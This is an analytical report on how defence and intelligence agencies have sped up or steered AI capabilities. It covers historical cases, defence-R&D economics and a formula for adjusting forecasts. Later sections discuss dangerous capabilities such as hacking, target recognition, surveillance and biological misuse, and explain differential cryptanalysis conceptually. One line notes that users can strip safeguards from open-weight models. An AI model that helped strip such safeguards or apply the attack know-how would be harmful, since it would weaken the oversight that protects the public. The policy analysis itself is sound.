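| Speech recognition | Spoken commands, then other people's calls | Shared data and tests | Unknown; IBM and AT&T had their own programmes | 26 (1971–1997) | Acceleration; steering for keyword search in neglected languages |
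| Face recognition, US | Match faces against police and visa files | Shared photographs and tests | Large until about 2006, small after 2014 | 24 (1993–2017) | Acceleration, then following |
| Face recognition, China | Identify and follow people on street cameras | Procurement, with access to data | 14% of firms had a government contract | Up to 3 | Acceleration |
| Link analysis and aerial video | Find terrorist networks, search drone footage | Research contracts and early purchases | Small for link analysis, probably large for aerial video | 6 (2003–2009) | Acceleration; some steering for aerial video |
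| Strategic Computing and driverless vehicles | Vehicle, pilot's assistant, fleet planner | Contracts with milestones, then prizes | DARPA had about 70% of federal AI money in the mid-1980s | 37 (1983–2020) | Failure in the 1980s, acceleration after 2004 |
| Deep learning and language models | Search images and text, later office and intelligence work | Grants, then procurement | Under 1% by 2025 | None | Slight acceleration, then following |
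| Finding software flaws | Defend networks automatically | Prizes | Small by 2026 | 5 (2014–2019) | Acceleration, then following |

### Counting the lags

For speech recognition, the lag runs from DARPA's first programme in 1971 to Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997. It would be 13 years if counted from the return of DARPA's speech funding. For driverless vehicles, the lag runs from Strategic Computing to Waymo's public taxi service in Phoenix, or 16 years if counted from the first desert race. For translation, it runs from DARPA's first yearly tests of Arabic and Chinese to Google's Arabic service. Starting with the CIA's 1956 grant to Georgetown would make it 50 years, but Google's system did not use Georgetown's rules.

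The other figures are weaker evidence. The American face recognition lag ends with the iPhone's face unlock, which owed little to the FERET programme of 1993. In China, economists measured firms' software output three years after their first police contract, so they would have missed any longer lag. Palantir's six-year lag runs from its founding to its adoption by a single bank, JPMorgan Chase, rather than to wide use. ForAllSecure's tool for finding software flaws went on sale after five years but never became popular. Language models have no lag because the public had ChatGPT in 2022, three years before the Pentagon opened its own portal.

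The lag depends heavily on how mature the technology was when the agency began, so a short lag does not imply strong influence. DARPA started its Arabic tests 13 years after IBM presented the statistical method, but it started work on driverless vehicles about two decades before any could cross a desert.

### Patterns and exceptions

Security agencies most clearly influenced the development of narrow capabilities, namely Arabic translation, keyword search in languages that companies ignored and, to a lesser extent, analysis of video from aircraft. No agency clearly made a broad capability, such as speech recognition, mature before another.

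All three narrow capabilities had few commercial buyers at the time, which fits the idea that agencies have most influence where nobody else is paying. But Russian translation in the 1950s and the land vehicle of the 1980s had hardly any either, and neither worked well enough to use as intended, so a sole buyer can decide what researchers attempt and still not get a working system.

Shared data and scoring also seem to have mattered more than grants alone. The CIA paid for four rival groups at Georgetown that had no common test, and only one was ready when it was time to compare them. DARPA's later collections of translated Arabic and Chinese were useful even to teams it did not pay. Similarly, in work on driverless vehicles, Martin Marietta's contract produced a machine that few researchers wanted even as a test bed, while five vehicles finished the second open race.

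Timing weakens both comparisons. The shared tests and races came decades later, when computers were much faster and methods that learn from data had replaced many hand-written rules. We therefore cannot use these cases to separate the effect of a good test from that of better technology. There are also exceptions. Palantir developed its software through trials with CIA analysts, without a public score. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab benefited from not having to pass yearly demonstrations. ImageNet, perhaps the most influential shared test, had no security agency among its listed sponsors.

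The agencies' influence shrank as private spending grew. DARPA supplied most federal AI money in the 1980s, but the Pentagon's AI budget request for fiscal 2025 was less than half a percent of what four technology companies invested that year, mostly in data centres. Public research money may fall further. Defense One reports that an April 2026 budget proposal would cut the Pentagon's applied research by about $1.3 billion. Governments also have power that doesn't depend on funding, though. The NSA has reportedly slowed down unreleased models that it did not pay to develop.

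### Does defence money add to private research?

Eight cases cannot show what usually happens when a security agency funds research. Economists have studied defence research across whole industries, where it could either reduce or increase companies' own research. If engineers are scarce, a government project may take them from a company's own work, which economists call crowding out. But a company can also use a government-funded laboratory for its other projects, and discoveries can help its rivals. Private research may then increase, an effect called crowding in.

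Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with two sets of data. One covers 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and the other follows French firms from 1980 to 2015. In simplified form, they estimated

log(private research) = α × log(government-funded research the year before) + controls + error

Here α is roughly the percentage by which private research rises when government-funded research rises by 1%. The controls remove lasting differences, such as those between French and German aerospace, and changes that affect an industry in every country. However, a government may fund an industry because it is struggling or thriving, and a simple comparison would then confuse the effect of the money with the government's reason for spending it.

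The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects private research only through its effect on government funding. Theirs combines a country's total defence research budget with the share each industry typically receives. That budget rises and falls with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, which have little to do with how research in a particular industry is going.

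Suppose a country adds $1 billion to its defence research budget after an attack. If aerospace typically receives 40% of such money and textiles 1%, the instrument predicts an extra $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. The economists can then check whether private research grows more in industries with larger predicted increases. They took the industry shares from American and French data, so the shares are less likely to reflect another country's plans for its own firms.

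On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in private research, though the French industry data showed a smaller increase of about 3.5%. In the working-paper version, Moretti and colleagues estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led companies to spend another $1.9 billion of their own.

A war also makes companies expect larger weapons orders, so they might do more research even without public money for it. Moretti and colleagues found that military spending on wages and on purchases other than research did not predict private research. This makes expected orders a less likely explanation, though the economists do not rule it out.

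This is good evidence that defence money can speed up an industry's research, but it does not show a change in the order of capabilities. The industries are as broad as chemicals or telecommunications equipment, so each may contain many competing capabilities. In the simple model of arrival times, if effort on each of two capabilities rises by 5%, both arrive about 5% sooner and in the same order. Extra spending may also produce little. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third rise in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

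Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, are more sceptical about defence research. They classified major changes in research funding at five American agencies since the Second World War and estimated their economic effects over the next 15 years. Private research rose after an increase in defence funding, but the rise later reversed, and they found little evidence of lasting productivity gains. Non-defence research did raise productivity. Secrecy may limit what other firms learn from military work, and most of the extra defence money goes into developing products. The benefits may also take more than 15 years to appear.

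The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because Moretti and colleagues mainly measured the response one year later. Some companies may have done planned research early and then done less afterwards.

### Direction and contract design

The best evidence that defence money can change the direction of research comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work in areas including radar, early computing and penicillin. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) compares American and foreign patenting across technologies that received different amounts of funding from the office. By 1970, American patenting in the most heavily funded quarter of technologies had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting. The two had followed similar trends before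 the war.

American invention shifted towards electronics and communications under the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and the shift outlasted the office. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to local clusters of firms and inventors, which kept attracting newcomers without depending on further federal money. Early DARPA grants to a few AI laboratories may have had a similarly lasting effect.

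Patents show where inventors worked, so they are only indirect evidence of which capability came first. War damage may also have held back foreign electronics in particular. The wartime effort was also exceptionally large. At its peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the modern share. DARPA's role in AI research from the 1960s was comparably large or larger, but it is much smaller today.

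The wording of a contract can matter as much as the money. The US Air Force's research programme for small businesses traditionally asked for closely specified products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that had never won an award from the programme before.

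Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award improved none of these, but made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success. But the ranking came from three evaluators who scored independently, and the cutoff did not depend on their scores, so the researchers had little freedom to choose comparisons that favoured the reform.

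Open competitions produced more innovation partly because firms could adapt technology they were already developing for private customers. An agency that uses them may therefore speed up more work but have less say over its direction, which is a problem if it wants one particular capability. DARPA's shared tests in speech and translation avoided some of this problem because they specified the task and left the method open, unlike a request for a paint substitute, which also specifies much of the product.

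### The missing failures

People remember the programmes that led to Siri or Waymo and forget most of the others, so a history of successes will exaggerate the agencies' influence. The Potomac Institute, a think tank, called DARPA's record excellent because the agency had put more than 120 products or technologies into fielded systems over forty years, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts DARPA made.

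Even auditors have struggled to work out DARPA's success rate. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, covers 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed since fiscal 2010. DARPA defined and tracked its results so inconsistently that the auditors could not reliably say how often the technology had reached military users. Historians have had similar trouble. According to *ARPA and SCI*, Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff to name any Strategic Computing document that they could take at face value, and the staff could not think of one.

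Including failures reduces this bias. Russian translation, the 1980s land vehicle and Total Information Awareness all suggest that the agencies' power was limited. But these failures are famous, and a small programme that ended without a product or a public argument leaves much less to study. The eight cases therefore probably still make the agencies look somewhat too influential. Secrecy may have the opposite effect, because classified successes would be missing too.

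A fairer test would trace the outcome of every AI programme an agency started in a given decade. GAO did something similar on a small scale when it picked ten completed DARPA programmes at random, but it drew them from all the agency's fields and only from programmes that DARPA counted as successes.

### Did the agencies pick ripe technology?

The ten programmes GAO reviewed support a different objection, that agencies back whatever is about to mature anyway. In those programmes, the two most important factors in getting a technology into use were existing military or commercial demand and a link to research DARPA had long supported, and both were usually present when a programme began. *ARPA and SCI* likewise describes DARPA's managers as surfers who follow growing trends and drop dead ends. It expresses doubt that such a small organisation can make a technology work before its time.

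The dates often fit this view. Statistical translation, probabilistic relational models and deep networks all existed before the DARPA programmes that later promoted them. When agencies chose less mature technology, as with machine translation of Russian and the autonomous land vehicle, they mostly failed. Speech recognition is a partial exception. DARPA started its 1971 programme against expert advice, and the Harpy system still met the main numerical targets, although in a narrow test.

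However, researchers do not automatically apply a mature method to every task. By 2001 they knew how to build a statistical translator, but nobody had assembled enough translated Arabic text to train a good one. An agency that gets involved after a method has matured can still influence which use comes first, provided that companies are not already working on that use.

### Who influenced whom?

An agency's stated need may also come from the researchers who hope to meet it. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment". They found that techniques appeared in the Pentagon's 2007–2023 calls for basic research shortly after becoming prominent in universities. One social science call from 2013 changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in models popular at the time.

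In many calls for proposals, agencies praise a technique, point to a weakness under realistic conditions and ask for research to fix it. For example, one agency wrote that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, had succeeded at chess and Go but might not work on practical problems. Such calls give researchers a reason to adapt a fashionable method to military conditions, but the method still comes from the researchers.

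In 2017 and 2018 the same calls for proposals still cited deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. By then deep networks had dominated image recognition for about five years, and DARPA had been funding them for even longer. Views within the Pentagon differed, and these particular programmes cannot have drawn universities to deep learning.

Widder and colleagues describe their findings as indicative and do not measure how often ideas came from researchers and how often from agencies. But their argument fits several of the eight cases. Léon Dostert chose Russian for the 1954 translation demonstration partly to attract government money, and Daphne Koller's early results led DARPA to ask for more probabilistic work on link analysis. An agency's announcement is therefore poor evidence that the idea came from the agency.

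Agencies and researchers influenced each other, but not equally in everything, because researchers who depend on an agency still have to propose work it wants. Carnegie Mellon University receives 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to university figures that Widder and colleagues cite. Across the eight cases, researchers and companies supplied most of the methods, while the agencies had more influence over the tasks and conditions, such as Arabic news, noisy telephone calls and trucks seen from the air.

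## Forecasting with security demand, and timelines for dangerous capabilities

If security agencies mainly influence which tasks researchers attempt and under what conditions, their plans should be more useful for forecasting narrow capabilities than for forecasting AI in general. The usual forecasting methods make little use of these plans.

### How forecasters date AI capabilities

Most forecasts extend a past trend. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of tasks the best models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. If that trend continued, models would reach eight-hour tasks after three more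 doublings, or about 21 months.

Other forecasters survey experts. In late 2023, the combined answers of 2,778 AI researchers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Demand from security agencies barely affects the trend in computing, because companies now pay for most of it, but it has more effect on trends in test scores. When an agency pays for a public test, as DARPA did for telephone speech, forecasters get a trend they can extend. Many tasks that only agencies care about have no such test. METR's tasks are mostly programming and research problems, so its trend is a poor guide to when software will recognise a camouflaged truck. Experts may allow for military demand when they answer surveys, but forecasters can't tell how much if a survey asks only for a date.

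Scenarios give governments a larger role. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading American AI company in late 2026 for hacking, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy slows the process. China's government pools its companies' research and puts about half the country's AI computing into one project. State demand in this scenario affects how much computing each side has, and therefore how fast it advances. The order in which capabilities mature depends more on the American company's decision to automate AI research first. The calculations behind the scenario's dates relied on METR's trend and benchmark scores, and had no separate term for agency demand.

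In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, described eight possible futures that differ in how centralised the development of advanced AI is. It focused on which countries would gain power and did not estimate when particular capabilities would arrive.

### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

The eight cases suggest a way to add security demand to an ordinary forecast:

1. Define the capability as a task with a pass mark, and estimate how many years it would take without any agency money. Call this B.
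2. Read what the agency publishes. Give more weight to a dataset or an open test than to a grant call, and treat a purchase mainly as evidence about adoption. A prize suggests that the sponsor thinks the task is nearly feasible.
3. Estimate s, the agency's share of all the effort that helps with this task. Its share of AI spending in general is the wrong figure, because it may supply nearly all the data for a narrow task.
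4. Estimate q, the chance that the programme delivers.
5. Compare the new date with the dates of capabilities that would otherwise have come first.

In the simple model of arrival times, a programme that works shortens the wait from B to B × (1 − s). If the programme fails, the wait is still B. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

expected wait = B × (1 − q × s)

The earlier cases suggest a starting value for q. Of the eleven programmes with a fairly clear aim and result, six delivered roughly what their sponsors wanted: the Arabic and Chinese translation tests, FERET, the Navy's fleet planner, the driverless races and the two hacking contests. The other five did not: Russian translation, the land vehicle, the Pilot's Associate, the target of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned, and Total Information Awareness. That is a success rate of 55%, from a small sample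 of well-known programmes. A forecaster could start near one half, then go higher if the method already works on a similar task and lower if the programme depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

Step 2 is becoming harder because agencies increasingly deal with AI companies in private, whereas DARPA calls are public. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading developers. The requests agencies make through such relationships may never appear in a budget.

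### A forecast for Project Maven

The Pentagon's March 2026 decision to make Maven a permanent programme is a good test of the procedure, because Army officers' 2024 estimates provide a benchmark: soldiers correctly identify tanks 84% of the time. The task is to forecast when Maven, which was right less than 30% of the time in snow, will reach that accuracy.

The evidence from step 2 is mixed. Maven has its own budget, and the Pentagon can label footage that no company has. But there is no open test to attract outside teams. Companies also improve the underlying vision software for their own reasons, which lowers the agencies' share of the useful effort. The method already works on clear images, so q should be above one half. All inputs in the table are judgements, and the waits are counted from December 2026.

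| | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without agency money (B) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Agencies' share of effort (s) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the programme delivers (q) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Expected wait in years | 0.7 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Date | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2034 |
| Years saved by the programme | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The forecast is therefore mid-2029, with a range from autumn 2027 to early 2034. The time saved varies less than the date and is roughly a year in all three columns. The officers' estimates are two years old, so the software may be closer to the target than assumed in the table. The Army may also keep later results secret, in which case nobody outside it could check the forecast.

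For step 5, suppose that electricity companies want drones that can spot damaged power lines under snow, and would develop them in three years without any security agency's involvement. In the central case, Maven would reach its target about five months before the companies, instead of a year after. That would be steering, but five months is small compared with the forecast's range of more than six years. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that the programme speeds up target recognition and still give a change in the order no more than a 50% chance.

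### Dangers with and without a state buyer

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are eager to buy software that can attack computer networks, but they have little effect on when it arrives. The skill comes largely from general progress in programming, which companies pay for. If a hacking ability is two years away and agencies supply 2% of the relevant effort, even a programme that is certain to work brings it forward by about 15 days (2 × 0.02 × 365). Trends in general programming ability are therefore a better basis for forecasting hacking abilities than military budgets.

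Agencies have more effect on who gets the ability and when. In July 2026, Britain's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If the gap holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in June should be available to download between October and January. Once it is available, an agency can do little to restrict it, because developers cannot recall the files and users can remove the safeguards.

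Target recognition is the dangerous capability for which security demand matters most. Civilian tests are a weak guide to it because they rarely include infrared images or deliberately hidden vehicles. Forecasters should expect the capability sooner if a new collection of labelled military footage appears, or if a war produces one. A rise in the total military AI budget is much weaker evidence, because most of the money may go into vehicles or office software.

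Mass surveillance needs few new inventions. Software can already match faces, transcribe calls and find a person in recorded video from a written description. The remaining work is to connect these tools and have language models read the results, which would remove the need for thousands of analysts. Forecasts should therefore focus on deployment. Police purchases, which rose in China after local unrest, are a useful early sign of it. Laws and contracts can delay deployment for years in one country while another goes ahead, so a single date for the whole world would not be very useful.

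The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons. Agencies therefore cannot lawfully buy AI help with such weapons for offensive use, and forecasters have no public grant calls, prizes or contracts for it to track. Models would gain this ability mainly as a by-product of being good at science. A model that can explain to a vaccine researcher why a virus culture keeps failing may be able to give the same explanation to someone who wants to cause an epidemic.

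For this timeline, s is close to zero, and the date depends on general scientific ability and specialised biology software. Several developers may reach the capability at about the same time. In NIST's comparison of seven models, scores on difficult science questions ranged from 71.2% to 86.9%, a much narrower spread than for hacking. Such questions test knowledge and reasoning, but making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. Studies of how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory would be better evidence.

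State demand could still affect when AI gains dangerous biological capabilities, despite the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments pay for vaccines, drugs and outbreak detection, and the tools for that work can be misused. A government might also secretly violate the convention, as the Soviet Union did by running a very large biological weapons programme after ratifying it. Forecasters should assign some probability to a hidden programme, but public records of AI spending would not reveal its size.

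### Secret leads in cryptography

Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases of secret technical leads, because agencies and companies eventually admitted to several of them. These cases show how long a capability can exist before outsiders know about it.

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it, so two people do not have to meet or send a courier to agree on a secret key first. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ suggested in 1970 that this was possible. By 1973 GCHQ had a working scheme, which relied on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits that scheme to Ellis, but Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* and most other accounts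 credit it to Clifford Cocks. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

Academics independently made the same discoveries in public-key cryptography within a few years of GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the key-agreement method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA, a scheme equivalent to GCHQ's, in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. By then companies had built internet security on the academic versions, so GCHQ's lead had not made the civilian technology available any sooner.

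In the other case, a bank asked IBM in the early 1970s to protect the data from its cash machines. The resulting cipher became a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method. They designed the cipher to resist it but published nothing about the method.

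The method gets round the secret key by comparing two messages. DES repeatedly combines parts of a message with parts of the key, using an operation, written ⊕, that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If *a* and *b* are bits from two messages and *k* is a bit of the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so an attacker who chooses the two messages knows how they differ at this point without knowing the key. The next step of the cipher turns some differences into others more often than chance would. The attacker follows the most likely pattern of differences through the cipher's 16 rounds, looks for pairs of messages that fit it and works back to the key. IBM's design made every such pattern very unlikely. Even the improved attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by the machine under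 attack.

IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened the American advantage in code-breaking. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES. Coppersmith, who helped design the cipher, wanted to dispel that suspicion, but outsiders can check its resistance to the method. IBM knew of the method about 16 years before Sean Murphy published it in 1990.

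| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Scheme equivalent to RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

These are the leads that came to light. Any that remain secret are missing from the table, so the typical lead may be longer.

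### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

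On 2 December the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. It also published a joint statement with two other offices describing discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). British officials confirmed a new discovery, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, was affected. Neither the NSA nor the two AI companies named the algorithms.

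The week was confusing partly because Anthropic had announced, two days before the NSA's warning, that its models had found a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered this attack impractical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said it had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind those standards over the long run. The joint statement describes the weaknesses that led to the warning as unrelated to this work.

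VandeHei gives the fullest account of how long the secret lasted, but names no sources. He reports that private talks began in the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The public therefore learned of the discoveries roughly three to six months after the government did, and still does not know the methods.

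As with DES, companies made or used the discovery, and an agency influenced how much they published. But DES involved one company and a small circle of experts. In 2026 at least two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research with this point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause at American companies would therefore delay such discoveries elsewhere somewhat, but probably not by 16 years.

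The NSA may also have known of the weaknesses before the companies did. Its alarm is poor evidence either way, because an agency that had secretly used them for years would have just as much reason to worry once a commercial model could find them.

For forecasts, the most useful distinction is between general models and specific methods. A general model far ahead of the commercial ones would need enormous data centres, many scarce chips and hundreds of specialists, which are difficult to hide. Hidden leads in general ability are more likely to exist in companies' unreleased models, and to last months. A code-breaking method or a private collection of military images needs far fewer people. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson developed public-key cryptography in the 1970s without a data centre. A reasonable allowance for a hidden lead might be three to nine months for a general ability and up to several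 years for a narrow one. Narrow leads may now be shorter than in the 1970s if outside models can search for the same methods.

### Do abilities arrive together?

The procedure, like the arrival-time model, assumes that one capability can mature before another. If general-purpose models gain their abilities together, there is no order for an agency to change, and a forecaster needs to track only one trend. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offers some evidence that abilities do improve together. It reports "consistent gains in every domain" after the Beijing company gave its October 2026 model far more practice than its predecessor, Kimi K3, across hundreds of kinds of task.

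Moonshot also ran an unusually direct test of how security training data affects a model's ability to attack software. Its researchers noticed that the model improved at this as they gave it more practice, and they traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). They removed both but kept ordinary programming, then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything. The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice with the usual protections switched on.

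| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The scores for K3 and the DeepSeek model come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 percentage points over K3 without the removal and 47.7 with it, so five sixths of the improvement survived. This is strong evidence for the objection, because Moonshot tried to hold back one ability while improving the rest, and the score for that ability still more than doubled.

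The percentages slightly understate the removal's effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. K3 solved about one task for every two it failed, while the released model solved 4.3 for every one it failed and the unrestricted version solved 9.5. The removal therefore cut the odds of success by more than half, but they were still over eight times as high as K3's.

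Moonshot also started from K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about security, and removing material from the later stages could not erase that. Filtering the data from the beginning might have a larger effect, but it would cost much more. Even then, some of the skill would probably remain, because a model that can analyze how a program handles memory can work out how to misuse it.

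AISI found that Moonshot's open model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in early November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which is well within the gap AISI usually finds between closed and open models.

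Other comparisons show that models with similar scores in one ability can differ widely in another. The seven models NIST tested scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on a broad knowledge test but between 16.7% and 73.5% on a set of hacking exercises. The model with the lowest knowledge score was second best at the exercises. Hacking ability matched programming ability more closely. The same three models did best, and the same model did worst, on a test of attacking known flaws and a test of repairing software. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but a forecaster who predicted these models' hacking scores from their knowledge scores would have made large errors.

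Training on another model's answers may also make a model's abilities uneven. Moonshot's K3 was far behind leading American models at exploiting security flaws, although it was competitive in other areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this gap with the American government's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. A model trained this way would learn less about hacking if its source seldom answered questions about it. This mechanism is plausible, though the accusation is disputed between two rival governments.

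A buyer can still pay for specialised training, which is now the realistic way to steer AI capabilities for most tasks. Microsoft has introduced its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. An agency could likewise train a general model further on classified attacks or military footage. That would give it a better tool for a particular job at a small fraction of the cost of building the general model.

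Governments and developers have more control over release. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own scores, removing hacking ability from K3.1 Pro put the model just below an open model that DeepSeek had already released, but the unrestricted version would have been ahead. In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and the defence industry.

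A forecast for a dangerous capability should give separate dates for when it first exists in a laboratory, when agencies and selected companies can use it, when paying customers can use it, and when anyone can download it. Security demand can delay the later dates by months through testing before release, restricted access or export rules, at least until another developer publishes an equally capable model.
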